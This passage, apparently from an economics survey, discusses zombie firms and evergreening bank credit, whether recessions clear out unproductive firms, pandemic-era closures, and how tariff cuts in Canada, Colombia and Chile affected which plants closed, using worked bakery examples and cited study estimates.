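|---|---|---|---|
| Lower revenue productivity | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Lower physical productivity | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Hsieh and Klenow found that exit was at least as sensitive to revenue productivity in China and India as in the United States, perhaps because both countries were carrying out reforms. They estimated that exit was about 30 percent more sensitive to physical productivity in China than in the United States, and about 30 percent less sensitive in India. They had to infer physical productivity from sales, so their measure also includes demand and product quality.

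Hsieh and Klenow's American figure for revenue productivity is far below the 6.0 points that Foster and colleagues found for closures within a year. The two studies measure output differently, and Hsieh and Klenow also control for age, so their estimates are more useful for comparing countries than for predicting closure rates. The comparison between countries suggests that they differ less in how readily unproductive plants close than in how freely the remaining plants change size. The spread of input growth in India was about 40 percent of the American figure, although plants in the two countries faced shocks of nearly the same size.

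## Zombie firms and the credit that keeps them open

A business that keeps losing money normally closes when its cash runs out, but a lender can keep it open for years. Economists call a business a zombie firm if it stays open despite persistently earning too little to cover its interest, or despite failing some other test of viability. Different tests identify different firms as zombies, which partly explains the disagreement about how common they are and how much harm they do.

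### Three definitions

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, look for firms that borrow too cheaply. They calculate the least interest that even an excellent borrower with the same debts would expect to pay:

$$R^* = r_s B_s + \bar r_l B_l + r_b D$$

Here $B_s$ is the firm's short-term bank loans, $B_l$ its long-term bank loans and $D$ its bonds. The rate $r_s$ is what banks charge their best customers for short loans, $\bar r_l$ is the five-year average of what they charge those customers for long loans, and $r_b$ is the lowest rate on any convertible bond issued in the past five years. A firm that pays less interest than $R^*$ is a zombie that year. Caballero and colleagues deliberately leave profits out of this test, because if low profits made a firm a zombie, industries with many zombies would look unhealthy by definition.

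*The Walking Dead* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2018), an OECD study, counts a firm as a zombie if it is at least ten years old and its operating income has been lower than its interest for three years in a row. The minimum age excludes start-ups that have yet to make a profit. *Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020) requires only two years of earnings below interest, but the ratio of the stock market's valuation of the firm's assets to their replacement cost must also be below the industry median. The valuation test excludes firms of any age that are losing money but that investors expect to do well.

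Suppose Millbrook, a listed baking company founded fifteen years ago, owes $60 million in short-term loans and $40 million in long-term ones. With benchmark rates of 3 and 4 percent, $R^*$ is $3.4 million. Millbrook has earned $3 million a year before interest for the past three years.

| Millbrook's situation | Caballero and colleagues | Adalet McGowan and colleagues | Banerjee and Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|
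| Pays $4.5 million in interest, high market value | no | zombie | no |
| Pays $4.5 million in interest, low market value | no | zombie | zombie |
| Bank cut its interest to $2.5 million two years ago, low market value | zombie | no | no |

In the last row, the bank is rescuing Millbrook, so Millbrook is a zombie under the first definition. But the rescue also lifts Millbrook's earnings above its interest, so it no longer counts as a zombie under the other two.

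### Why a bank keeps lending

Peek and Chakraborty's *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* defines evergreening, in the narrow sense, as lending an unhealthy firm more money so that it can keep paying interest on its existing loans. The best-known case is Japan in the 1990s. Share prices fell by about 60 percent in three years and commercial land prices fell by about half over ten years, so many borrowers could no longer repay and their collateral no longer covered the loans.

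Suppose Millbrook's bank has lent it the whole $100 million and has $30 million more capital than regulators require. Under the Japanese rules that Caballero and colleagues describe, a bank that classified such a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70 percent of it. That would cost Millbrook's bank $70 million and take it below the legal minimum. If it restructured the loan instead, for example by lowering the interest, it would have to set aside at most $15 million, or 15 percent, and would stay above the minimum. A strong bank could take the larger loss and lend to someone else, but a weak one had good reason to restructure and hope that the borrower would recover or the government would step in.

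Millbrook then keeps its bakers and goes on selling bread. Other bakeries pay more for staff and accept lower prices than they would if Millbrook had closed, so they earn less and have less reason to expand. Some people who would have opened a bakery decide against it.

A simple version of Caballero and colleagues' model shows how this lowers productivity. It has 50 existing bakeries and 50 people who might open one, with efficiency scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Newcomers have better equipment, but the cost of opening exactly offsets that advantage. Profits fall as more bakeries operate.

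| | Existing bakeries that stay open | Newcomers that open | Lowest score among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Slump | 20 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Slump, with banks rescuing five bakeries | 25 | 18 | 0.63 |

The five rescued bakeries have scores between 0.50 and 0.60, while the two newcomers they keep out have scores between 0.60 and 0.63. The industry ends up with more bakeries, but some of them are less productive than the two newcomers that never opened.

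### Effects on healthy firms

Caballero and colleagues looked for subsidized credit among listed Japanese firms from 1981 to 2002, covering between 1,844 and 2,506 firms a year. The share of firms receiving it was between 5 and 15 percent until 1993 and above 25 percent in every year after 1994. Weighted by assets, the share was closer to 15 percent in the later years. These zombie firms held about 10 percent of manufacturing assets in 1996–2002 but 20 percent of construction assets, perhaps because manufacturers, unlike builders, faced foreign competition.

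In industries where zombies had increased most, job losses rose less during the 1990s and job creation fell further. Where zombies' share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, healthy firms' annual investment was lower by about 2.3 percent of their capital, and their employment grew 0.7 percentage points more slowly. The effect on investment is large, since the median healthy firm's annual investment was equal to between 9 and 22 percent of its capital across the five worst-affected industries. For a typical healthy wholesaler, the investment lost over ten years came to 43 percent of its capital.

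But zombies also invested less in these industries, which suggests that some of the decline came from bad business conditions. Counting only the extra decline at healthy firms reduces the wholesaler's loss to 17 percent of its capital. The extra effect on employment was also no longer statistically significant once Caballero and colleagues controlled for each firm's sales growth.

Adalet McGowan and colleagues applied the same method to data from nine OECD countries for 2003 to 2013. If the relationship is causal, the typical healthy firm would have invested 2 percent more in 2013 had the zombie share stayed at its 2007 level. More capital would also have gone to productive firms, raising productivity by about 0.7 percent in Italy and 1 percent in Spain.

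The evidence on entry is indirect. Where zombies held more of an industry's capital, the productivity gap between zombies and healthy firms was wider, especially for young healthy firms. That would happen if only unusually productive newcomers could enter. Young firms' employment growth was also particularly sensitive to the presence of zombies.

### The dispute over these estimates

Both studies compare the performance of healthy firms with that of zombies. *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini, 2020) argues that this comparison can go wrong mechanically, because researchers often use a firm's performance, openly or implicitly, to decide whether it is a zombie.

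Suppose growth rates in an industry follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a researcher classifies every firm growing more slowly than a fixed threshold as a zombie. A slump lowers every firm's growth by 3.6 points, which raises the zombie share from 5 to 10 percent. Average growth falls by 2.8 points among healthy firms but by only 0.6 points among zombies, because the new zombies are growing faster than the older ones. The researcher finds that healthy firms lost 2.2 points relative to zombies as the zombie share rose, even though no firm affected any other.

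This problem should be smaller under Caballero and colleagues' definition, but it may remain, because banks give concessions to firms that are doing badly. Their finding on productivity is harder to explain this way. In the example, the gap between healthy firms and zombies narrows as zombies spread, whereas both studies found that the productivity gap widened. However, a slump that hit some firms much harder than others could both widen the gap and create more zombies. The Japanese result also disappeared when Caballero and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between firms.

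A better test uses zombies that exist for reasons unrelated to their industry's performance. In *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2017), Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini used records of almost all lending relationships between banks and firms in Italy from 2004 to 2013 to compare firms whose banks had little capital with firms whose banks had more. Banks with little capital were less likely to cut credit to unviable firms. This lowered the failure rate of unviable firms and raised that of healthy ones, but had a negligible effect on healthy firms' growth and on productivity gaps between firms.

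In a later version of the Italian study, Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) again found that zombies were more likely to survive where more banks were weak, and that healthy firms did not grow more slowly there. They give evidence that lending to zombies also helped other firms during the recession. If Millbrook closes, the mill that supplies its flour loses a customer, and its former bakers have less to spend in local shops. Those losses can cancel what rival bakeries gain.

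Economists have not settled how zombie lending affects the wider economy. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) cites research on each side and describes these effects as less clearly understood than weak banks' reasons for such lending. The Italian results do not contradict the claim that weak banks keep unviable firms open. They do weaken the claim that healthy rivals grow much more slowly as a result, at least in a recession, when a firm's closure also reduces orders for other firms.

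### How common zombies are

By the OECD definition, zombies made up 2 percent of firms in France in 2013, 6 percent in Italy and 10 percent in Spain. In Italy they held 19 percent of the capital and employed 10 percent of the workers in the data. Firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to be zombies as firms with fewer than 20, possibly because banks and governments are more reluctant to let a large employer fail.

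Banerjee and Hofmann studied almost 32,000 listed companies in 14 advanced economies. The share of zombies rose from about 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017, and Economic Policy's *The Rise of Corporate Zombies*, a summary of their research, puts it at more than 17 percent. On average, these zombies had about a third as many employees as the other listed companies, so they had only 5 percent of the jobs.

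Their figure for the United States is close to 20 percent of listed companies, but economists at the Federal Reserve have found few zombies there. The figure is high partly because many listed companies are small, and small companies are more often zombies. In the English-speaking countries, about half of listed companies have sales below $50 million a year. Caballero and colleagues also ran their investment test on American firms for 1995 to 2004 and found no significant harm to healthy ones.

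Banerjee and Hofmann's earlier *The rise of zombie firms* (2018) found that lower interest rates tend to raise the zombie share, which fits the idea that cheap debt reduces the pressure to restructure or close. The rise in rates after 2022, which came after their data end, should therefore have closed some zombies. But it would also have caused some firms to be counted as zombies when they were no less efficient than before. If Millbrook's interest went from $2.5 million to $5 million when it renewed its loans, the bakery's earnings would no longer cover it. A firm with an old fixed-rate loan could also appear to receive a subsidy, because it paid less than the new benchmark. A change in the zombie share since 2022 is therefore poor evidence of a change in how fast markets remove inefficient firms.

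Government subsidies can also keep weak firms open without help from a bank. *Do government subsidies lead to TFP losses* (2025) treats zombie firms as one way subsidies reduce productivity. In its data, zombies had an average TFP score of 6.03, compared with 6.45 for otherwise similar firms.

### Recovery, closure and relapse

Most zombies recover. Of the 12,727 cases since the mid-1980s that Banerjee and Hofmann identified, 8,060 had stopped being zombies and 2,955 had left the market through bankruptcy, liquidation, merger or takeover. But recovery is often temporary. In 2017, a recovered zombie had a 17 percent chance of becoming a zombie again within a year, up from about 5 percent in 2005. For a firm that had never been a zombie, the chance was about 3 percent.

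Zombie firms take a median of seven years to recover, according to one estimate. Yearly figures imply shorter spells. About 70 percent of zombies in the late 1980s were still zombies a year later, and 85 percent in 2017. If those rates held steady, half of a group would recover or close within about two years at the first rate and four at the second. The seven-year estimate is probably longer because it leaves out firms that closed before recovering.

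Zombies leave the market at a rate of 9 percent a year, compared with 4 percent for other firms. Over a longer period the difference is smaller than these rates suggest, because many zombies recover. Five years after firms first became zombies, their survival rate was about 7 percentage points lower than that of other firms. The median zombie left the market after 12 years and the median non-zombie after 15.

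The zombies that left had higher productivity and smaller losses than the zombies that stayed, but they also had more debt (29 percent of assets, compared with 21) and higher interest payments. Takeovers may explain part of this, since buyers would prefer the better firms. Caballero and colleagues cite research finding that in many Japanese industries, too, the firms that closed were more productive than the survivors. Among firms already in trouble, debt seems to affect survival more than efficiency does.

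### How much delay credit adds

Nobody has directly measured how much longer credit keeps an unviable firm open, because that would require knowing when the same firm would have closed without it. The Italian comparison of weak and strong banks comes closest, and it shows that credit delays failure.

The exit rate gives a rough upper limit on how long help keeps zombie firms open. If a group of them never recovered and 9 percent left each year, half would be gone after about seven years. If all of them would have closed within a year without help, the help adds about six years for the median firm. Credit probably accounts for only part of that. Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombies' debts shrink by about 4 percent a year on average, and that zombies raise more money from new shares, relative to their assets, than other companies do. But their interest payments are about the same share of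 assets as other companies', which is low for such risky borrowers, so lenders seem to be subsidizing some of them.

The law also affects how long zombie firms stay open. *Fear the walking dead*, an OECD study, found that making it easier to close or restructure a firm made exit more effective and helped the most productive firms to restructure.

Zombies also shrink while they stay open. Employment at the zombies Banerjee and Hofmann studied fell by about 7 percent a year, while at other companies it grew by almost 4 percent. At those rates, if a zombie stayed open for six extra years, its workforce would shrink by about half relative to those of other companies.

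## Whether recessions clear out unproductive firms

A weak firm that survives for years while the economy is growing may not survive a recession. Many economists have expected the least productive firms to close first when sales fall, an idea called the cleansing hypothesis. If it is right, market selection happens partly in bursts, and an industry could change much more in one bad year than its average yearly change over several decades suggests.

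### How a slump could remove the least productive

The standard model comes from Caballero and Hammour (1994), in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*. Technology improves steadily, but each production unit, such as a plant, keeps the technology of the year in which it opened. The oldest units are therefore the least productive. If every unit costs 1 to run and a unit of age $a$ produces $A(t-a)$, the oldest one still open just breaks even:

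$$P(t)\,A(t-\bar a) = 1$$

Here $P$ is the product price and $\bar a$ is the age at which owners scrap a unit. Suppose a bakery costs $1,000 a day to run, the oldest bakeries make 400 loaves a day, and bread sells for $2.50. If a slump cuts the price to $2.40, a bakery must make 417 loaves a day to break even. If equipment improves by 2 percent a year, bakeries built within about two years of the oldest ones would close.

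But the price may not fall. Suppose that 20 old bakeries close and 20 new ones open in a normal year. If demand drops by 20 bakeries' worth of bread and nobody opens a new bakery that year, the others can sell as much as before at the same price, and no old bakery closes early. Caballero and Hammour call this insulation. In their model, it is complete when the cost of opening a production unit doesn't depend on how many others are opening. If each unit costs more to open when many open at once, investors spread openings over good and bad years, and a slump closes some old units early.

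In American manufacturing, job losses rise more in recessions than job creation falls, so the fall in creation only partly insulates existing jobs. Caballero and Hammour tested whether this happens because investors spread out their openings. If so, job losses should jump sharply in recessions while job creation varies more evenly, because recessions are shorter and sharper than expansions. The data showed this pattern.

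The American motor industry in the Great Depression is a stark example of a downturn clearing out less productive plants. Plant closures accounted for a third of the fall in employment, and most of the plants that closed were smaller, less productive ones that still relied on skilled craftsmen. Plants that had adopted mass production were more likely to survive. Between 1929 and 1931, 60 plants closed and 13 opened. However, the industry was already partway through a major change in technology, so the Depression may have eliminated more unproductive plants there than a recession normally would.

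Even the model's creators conjectured that the effect on productivity "is likely to be small and may be dwarfed by other factors" (quoted in Ouyang 2005).

### Why the wrong firms might close

A recession can close productive firms that have too much debt. Suppose the price of a loaf falls to $2.10. Northside, which makes loaves for $2.00, still earns $50 a day, but it has a $100,000 loan due this month and its bank has stopped renewing loans. Southside, whose loaves cost $2.50, loses $160 a day, but its owner has $60,000 in savings and can keep going for a year. Northside closes first, although it is the more productive bakery.

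Whether tight credit reverses the cleansing effect of recessions depends on which firms borrow most. Gadi Barlevy argued that the most efficient businesses often need the most outside money, so tight credit hurts them more. Sophie Osotimehin and Francesco Pappadà built a model in which credit problems close some productive firms, but recessions still clear out unproductive ones on balance, because productive firms can survive with less wealth of their own.

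Recessions may also prevent good firms and good jobs from getting started. A slump may close an excellent new firm before its owner has learned how good it is, which Min Ouyang calls the scarring effect. Barlevy described a similar problem for workers, which he called the sullying effect. With fewer vacancies, people stay longer in jobs that don't suit them.

Caballero and Hammour themselves later became more doubtful. In *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction*, they argue that an efficient economy would concentrate both job creation and job destruction in recessions, because reorganizing should cost less then. A bakery that shuts for a month to refit, for example, loses fewer sales in a recession. But when employers and workers cannot write complete contracts, old jobs can disappear without new ones replacing them at the same time.

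### American recessions before and after 2007

Foster and colleagues tested the hypothesis with the manufacturing records they had used to measure selection in normal years. They let the effect of productivity on a plant's growth vary with unemployment in its state, and let that relationship change during the Great Recession, the severe downturn that accompanied the financial crisis of 2008. In their estimates, one log point of extra productivity raises a plant's growth over the next year by

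$$b = 0.159 + 2.182\,C + G\,(0.030 - 2.961\,C)$$

where $C$ is the change in the state's unemployment rate over that year, and $G$ is 1 between March 2007 and March 2010 and 0 otherwise. A rise of 3 percentage points makes $C$ equal to 0.03.

The interaction term, 2.182, measures how much a rise in unemployment strengthens the effect of productivity. Before 2007, a 3-percentage-point rise in unemployment added 2.182 × 0.03 = 0.065 to the normal effect of 0.159. During the Great Recession, the interaction term was 2.182 − 2.961 = −0.779, so productivity had a weaker effect in states where unemployment rose more.

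The table applies these estimates to two plants, one a standard deviation above its industry's average productivity and one a standard deviation below. Their productivity differs by 0.72 log points, so their growth differs by $0.72\,b$. The exit column uses the same calculation with the estimates for closure. The last column gives the study's estimate of how much an industry's productivity rises in a year because jobs move to more productive plants.

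| | Response $b$ | Growth gap, percentage points | Gap in exit rates, percentage points | Gain from reallocation, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 0.159 | 11 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Before 2007, unemployment up 1 point | 0.181 | 13 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Before 2007, unemployment up 3 points | 0.224 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Great Recession, up 1 point | 0.181 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Great Recession, up 3 points | 0.166 | 12 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

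Earlier recessions therefore did some cleansing. The growth measure counts closures double, so the growth gap overstates the effect on jobs. In a sharp contraction before 2007, the more productive plant kept about 10 percentage points more of its jobs than the less productive one, compared with about 7 in a normal year.

A recession can close many plants without much increasing the advantage that productive plants have over unproductive ones. In the states hit hardest by the Great Recession, many more plants closed, and productive plants still did better, but their advantage was barely larger than normal. For a plant of average productivity, a 3-percentage-point rise in unemployment went with a 1.5-point higher chance of closing in earlier recessions and a 6.2-point higher chance in the Great Recession.

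The evidence that the Great Recession was different is only moderately strong. The estimate of −2.961 has a standard error of 1.619, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6.1 to 0.2. The data are also consistent with a gap that grew more slowly than in earlier recessions instead of shrinking.

Idle capacity could also distort the results, because a plant that loses orders and leaves some machines unused looks less productive even if its methods are unchanged. Foster and colleagues controlled for this with each plant's energy use relative to its capital, and the results held.

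Before 2007, recessions cleared out unproductive plants mostly among young firms. The growth gap between these firms' high- and low-productivity plants widened from 17 percentage points to more than 25 in a sharp contraction before 2007, but to only 21 in the Great Recession. For plants of firms at least five years old, the estimated gap rose from 10 to about 12 points in a sharp contraction before 2007, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish this from no change. Both high- and low-productivity plants of these older firms did worse than usual.

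Across the whole private economy, firms created far fewer jobs in the Great Recession. Before it, a 1-point rise in a state's unemployment rate went with a 0.6-point fall in the job creation rate and a 1.2-point rise in the job destruction rate, so more jobs moved between businesses overall. In the Great Recession, the same rise in unemployment went with a 1.0-point fall in creation and only a 0.8-point rise in destruction.

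Insulation would produce this pattern, because existing firms face less pressure when fewer new firms open. A collapse in lending to new firms would too. Foster and colleagues consider the financial crisis a clear candidate for the cause, since selection changed most among young firms, but they lacked the data on each firm's access to credit needed to test this.

### Productivity, profit and debt in Europe

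*Reallocation and productivity during the Great Recession* (Domini and Moschella, 2018) found a similar result in France, using data on almost all manufacturing firms with employees from 2002 to 2013. One log point of extra output per hour was associated with employment growth that was 6.6 percentage points higher in normal years and 6.1 points higher in 2008–2010. It was also associated with a risk of closing that was 30.7 percent lower in normal years and 29.2 percent lower in the crisis. Both relationships weakened slightly in the crisis, whereas cleansing would have strengthened them. The weakening came mostly from industries that depend heavily on outside finance, as the credit explanation predicts.

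A collapse in world trade also hurt exporters, which are on average more productive than other firms. French exporters normally grew 2.4 percentage points faster than similar firms that sold only at home, but in the crisis they grew only 1.4 points faster.

About 8 percent of French manufacturing firms closed in a typical year, but only 6.3 percent closed in 2009, the worst year of the slump, followed by 9.4 percent in 2010. The average for the two years was 7.9 percent, which is close to normal. Firms cut jobs first and closed later. Domini and Moschella suggest that some owners were determined to hold on, and that a closure early in one year often reflects trouble in the year before. A count of closures at the bottom of a recession can therefore be misleading.

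A review of research on several countries suggests that financial crises often fail to clear out unproductive firms. In Japan, the movement of resources to productive firms sped up in every recession between 1980 and 2012 except the Great Recession. In Indonesia, the link between firms' productivity and their survival weakened after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. In Portugal, the downturn after 2008 cleared out some unproductive firms, but firms' difficulty in borrowing reduced this effect.

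Landini (2016), in *Distortions in Firm Selection During Recessions*, studied 6,865 manufacturers in France, Italy and Spain. About 15 percent had closed by 2015, not counting mergers. Higher profit and higher output per worker before the crisis each made closure less likely in all three countries. Across the whole sample, profit one standard deviation higher lowered the chance of closing by about 4 percentage points, and output per worker one standard deviation higher lowered it by about 3.

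About 14 percent of the firms had above-average profit but below-average productivity. Roughly half of these had low labour and investment costs. Landini attributes the others' profits mainly to advantages in demand, such as a local market that rivals find hard to reach or long-standing ties with buyers. Southside was such a firm when people would pay 70 cents more for its bread. The high-profit, low-productivity firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to close in Italy and 6.1 points less likely in Spain, even compared with firms that had the same profit and productivity. In France the difference was too small to rule out chance.

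Landini argues that demand advantages protect firms more in a deeper recession, since Spain suffered the worst slump of the three countries and France the mildest. This evidence is weak because the countries can differ in many other ways and the study doesn't compare closures in the recession with those in normal years. The study is more convincing evidence that inefficient firms with good profits could survive a severe recession.

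Debt also mattered. Interest payments averaged 2.5 percent of sales at firms that later closed, compared with 1.5 percent at survivors. In *Firm survival during economic downturns*, Arrighetti, Bartoloni and Landini (2019) argue that survival in a recession depends only to a limited extent on efficient production, and more on a firm's skills and ability to cope with a hostile market.

### Closures during and after the pandemic

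The pandemic that began in 2020 was a different kind of shock, because governments ordered restaurants, gyms and many shops to close regardless of how productive they were, and a business's losses depended heavily on whether it could serve customers at a distance. Governments also gave firms grants, wage subsidies and cheap loans. This support could save a good restaurant that had no customers for six months, but it could also keep open one that would have failed even without the pandemic.

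If support had only postponed many failures, closures should have jumped after it ended. American businesses founded in March 2019 were about as likely to survive five years as those that opened in 2013, so there is no sign of lasting damage of that kind among young firms. The Paycheck Protection Program, the largest American support scheme for small firms, stopped taking applications in 2021, almost three years before the 2019 group reached its fifth year.

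Those totals cannot show whether the businesses that closed were less productive than those that survived. Strong demand after the lockdowns may also have saved firms that would have failed in a slower recovery. Older businesses, which have more savings but more debt than younger ones, may have fared differently.

Americans also started many more businesses during the pandemic, whereas job creation collapsed after 2007. Existing firms therefore did not get the relief from competition during the pandemic that a fall in openings can bring, although most of the new businesses were too small to take many customers from them at first.

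### How much faster selection becomes, and for how long

In the American estimates, a plant 0.20 log points less productive than average normally grows about 3.2 percentage points more slowly over a year than an average plant, counting closures double. In a sharp contraction before 2007, the gap widened to 4.5 points because the response of growth to productivity rose by about 40 percent, from 0.159 to 0.224. In an equally sharp contraction during the Great Recession, the gap was 3.3 points.

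The increase lasts only while unemployment is rising, because $C$ measures the change in unemployment over a year, not its level. One year of sharp contraction would raise the total response over a decade by about 4 percent. If unemployment rose by 3 points in each of two years, the total would rise by about 8 percent.

The recovery may cancel even that. Suppose unemployment rises by 3 points in one year and then falls by 1 point in each of the next three. The formula gives a response of 0.224 in the first year and 0.137 in each of the other three, for an average of 0.159, the same as in a normal year. On this reading, a recession makes some closures happen earlier without adding to the total. This result depends on the formula's assumption that falling unemployment weakens selection as much as rising unemployment strengthens it. Foster and colleagues did not test that assumption separately.

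Using data on job creation and destruction, Caballero and Hammour found in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* that recessions reduce total restructuring once the recovery is included. In *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000), they link this to the tight credit that follows a crisis. The rate of selection in normal years is therefore a reasonable guide to how much business a high-cost firm will lose over ten years, even if a recession is likely. A recession could matter much more to a forecast for the next year or two.

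## What happened to weak firms when trade was opened

Unlike a recession, a tariff cut can permanently expose firms to more competition. Suppose a foreign bakery can deliver a loaf to Southside's town for $2.20. With a 20 percent tariff, that loaf costs $2.64, which is more than the $2.50 Southside spends to make one. If the tariff is removed, Southside would lose money by matching the foreign price, but Northside would not, because it makes a loaf for $2.00.

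Tariff cuts are also useful to researchers because they start on a known date and differ between industries. If clothing makers lose 15 points of protection and sawmills lose none, researchers can use the sawmills to estimate roughly what would have happened to clothing makers without the cut. Most models predict that stronger competition makes unproductive producers either improve or close, as Syverson (2012) notes in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*. Researchers can tell which of the two happened by following plants through a tariff cut, but not by comparing markets at a single date, as he did with concrete.

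### How exports can close plants at home

In the Southside example, cheaper imports cause the harm. Marc Melitz showed in 2003 that freer trade can also close plants that face no foreign competition. According to Syverson, models like his now dominate how economists think about trade.

In Melitz's model each firm has a fixed productivity $\varphi$ and sells its own variety of a product. It pays a fixed cost $f$ to operate and a further fixed cost $f_x$ if it exports. Tariffs and transport multiply the cost of goods sold abroad by $\tau$. Profits from home sales and from exports are

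$$\pi_{\text{home}} = B\varphi^{\sigma-1} - f, \qquad \pi_{\text{export}} = \tau^{1-\sigma}B\varphi^{\sigma-1} - f_x$$

where $\sigma$ again measures how easily buyers switch between varieties, and $B$ falls when competitors multiply or wages rise relative to prices. Only the more productive firms sell enough abroad to cover $f_x$.

When two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods, $\tau$ falls and exporting pays better. Exporters hire more people, which raises wages relative to prices, and $B$ falls until a newcomer can expect only to recover the cost of entering. The least productive firm that can survive has productivity

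$$\varphi^* = \left(\frac{f}{B}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

so a lower $B$ raises the cutoff.

The table gives an example in which two identical countries cut trade costs from 30 to 20 percent. In the example, $\sigma$ is 4, the two fixed costs are equal, and productivity follows a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 4, so most firms are close to the cutoff and a few are far above it.

| Firms, by what they do after the cut | Share of original firms | Change in sales, relative to wages |
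|---|---|---|
| Close | 9% | – |
| Still sell only at home | 47% | −7% |
| Start exporting | 9% | +47% |
| Continue exporting | 35% | +1% |

The productivity cutoff rises by 2.4 percent, but 9 percent of firms close because so many were just above the old level. A firm that was 10 percent more productive than the old cutoff stays open but loses some sales. Like Syverson's models, this one leaves out how long the adjustment takes and any way for firms to become more productive.

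### Canada after 1988

The free trade agreement between Canada and the United States took effect on 1 January 1989. For most industries, it removed tariffs in equal steps over five or ten years. Trefler (2004), in *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, considers it an unusually clean test of freer trade because it wasn't part of a larger set of reforms or a response to a crisis. Canada's average tariff on American goods was only 8.1 percent in 1988, but a quarter of its industries had tariffs above 10 percent.

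Governments often protect industries that are already declining, so a simple comparison might blame the agreement for a decline that began earlier. Trefler therefore looked at how much each industry's yearly growth changed between two periods:

$$g_i^{1988\text{–}96} - g_i^{1980\text{–}86} = \theta + \beta_C\,\Delta\tau_i^{C} + \beta_U\,\Delta\tau_i^{U} + \text{controls}$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth of either employment or output per hour in industry $i$, $\Delta\tau_i^{C}$ is the change in Canada's tariff, and $\Delta\tau_i^{U}$ is the change in the American tariff. Both periods start just before a recession and end during an expansion. The controls include growth in the same industry in the United States.

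In the third of industries where Canada cut tariffs most, including brewing, shipbuilding and most clothing, tariffs fell by an average of 10 percentage points. Over eight years, the cuts lowered employment in these industries by 12 percent and raised output per hour by 15 percent. At plants that stayed open throughout, output per hour rose by about 8 percent. Trefler concludes that at least half of the industries' gain came from less productive plants closing or shrinking.

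He had to infer that share by subtraction, because he couldn't track openings and closures in the Canadian records. The 8 percent is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 17 percent, and it comes mostly from large plants. An earlier draft with the same title, Trefler (2001), attributed half of a 17 percent rise in output per hour to plant turnover and better technical efficiency, and found no contribution from market share moving to more productive plants. Closures play a role in both versions, but the findings differ on shifts in market share between surviving plants.

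For a Canadian plant, losing 10 points of tariff protection was much like having its costs rise 10 percent relative to those of American rivals, except that every Canadian plant in the industry was affected at once. By the draft's estimates, output and the number of plants each fell by about 10 percent in the hardest-hit industries, or 1.3 percent a year over eight years, whereas about 8 percent of American manufacturing plants close in a normal year. The output estimate is rough, because the draft's figure for job losses is 15 percent, and with each remaining worker producing 17 percent more, output should have stayed about steady. The tariffs also came down over several years, so many plants kept part of their protection during that time, although Trefler writes that the worst of the adjustment happened immediately.

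Customers switched suppliers faster than Canadian plants closed. In the same industries, the tariff cuts raised imports from the United States by about 70 percent. Some of that increase replaced imports from other countries, which fell by about a third.

The American tariff cuts are a test of Melitz's mechanism because they gave Canadian plants a larger export market without exposing them to more imports. Trefler reports that his student Alla Lileeva found that these cuts raised employment at Canadian plants that exported and greatly reduced it at those that didn't. In the industries with the largest American cuts, output per hour at surviving plants rose 14 percent. These industries as a whole showed no clear productivity gain, probably because the new opportunities attracted young plants that were still less productive.

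### Which plants closed in Colombia and Chile

More closures raise productivity only if the plants that close are unproductive. *Trade and market selection* (Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Colombia, where the government cut tariffs sharply between 1990 and 1992. The average effective tariff, which also accounts for protection of related industries, fell from about 76 percent to 27 percent by 1992. Colombian records include the prices each plant charges and pays, so the study could measure physical productivity across manufacturing instead of in only a handful of simple products.

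The table shows, in percentage points, how much one extra log point lowered a plant's chance of closing within a year. About 8 percent of plants closed each year.

| | With a 60% tariff | With a 20% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Physical productivity | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Demand | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Revenue productivity, estimated separately | 2.9 | 3.1 |

In Colombia, the effect of physical productivity rose by 38 percent. The effect of productivity on American plants' growth rose by a similar amount during sharp contractions before 2007, but the Colombian increase lasts as long as the tariff stays low. The change for revenue productivity was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so a study with only sales data would have found no improvement in selection.

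In absolute terms, the tariff cut added little to the extra risk of closing that less productive plants faced. A plant 0.20 log points less productive than average had about 0.3 percentage points of extra risk a year under the high tariff and 0.4 points under the low one. The cut also raised the risk for a plant of average productivity by about 0.8 points, so much of the increase had little to do with how productive a plant was.

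Eslava and colleagues simulated five years of plant closures under the old tariffs and under the new ones. With the new tariffs, better selection of plants raised average productivity by about 2 percent (0.021 log points). The tariff reform also raised physical productivity within plants by about 3 percent and strengthened the link between productivity and market share. Colombia was changing its rules on labour, finance and taxes in the same years. The researchers controlled for those reforms with an index and relied on differences in tariffs between industries, but the index can't capture how each reform affected each industry. Their data also leave out most plants with fewer than ten workers, so some plants counted as closed had only become very small.

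Chile cut tariffs that had exceeded 100 percent in the mid-1970s to a uniform 10 percent by 1979. Pavcnik (2002), in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, found that about 35 percent of the Chilean plants in her data closed between 1979 and 1986, and that these were about 8 percent less productive than the plants that continued. Manufacturing productivity rose by 19.3 percent. Pavcnik attributed 12.7 percentage points of this rise to resources moving towards more productive plants and 6.6 to improvement within plants.

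The Olley–Pakes formula she uses doesn't separate out closures, so some of the 6.6 points probably came from unproductive plants closing rather than from plants improving. Better evidence of improvement is that productivity grew 3 to 10 percent more at plants competing with imports than at plants whose products faced little foreign trade. Her data also begin after most of the tariff cuts and include a severe recession in 1982 and 1983, so not all of the 35 percent closed because of trade.

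### Chinese competition and the dispute over innovation

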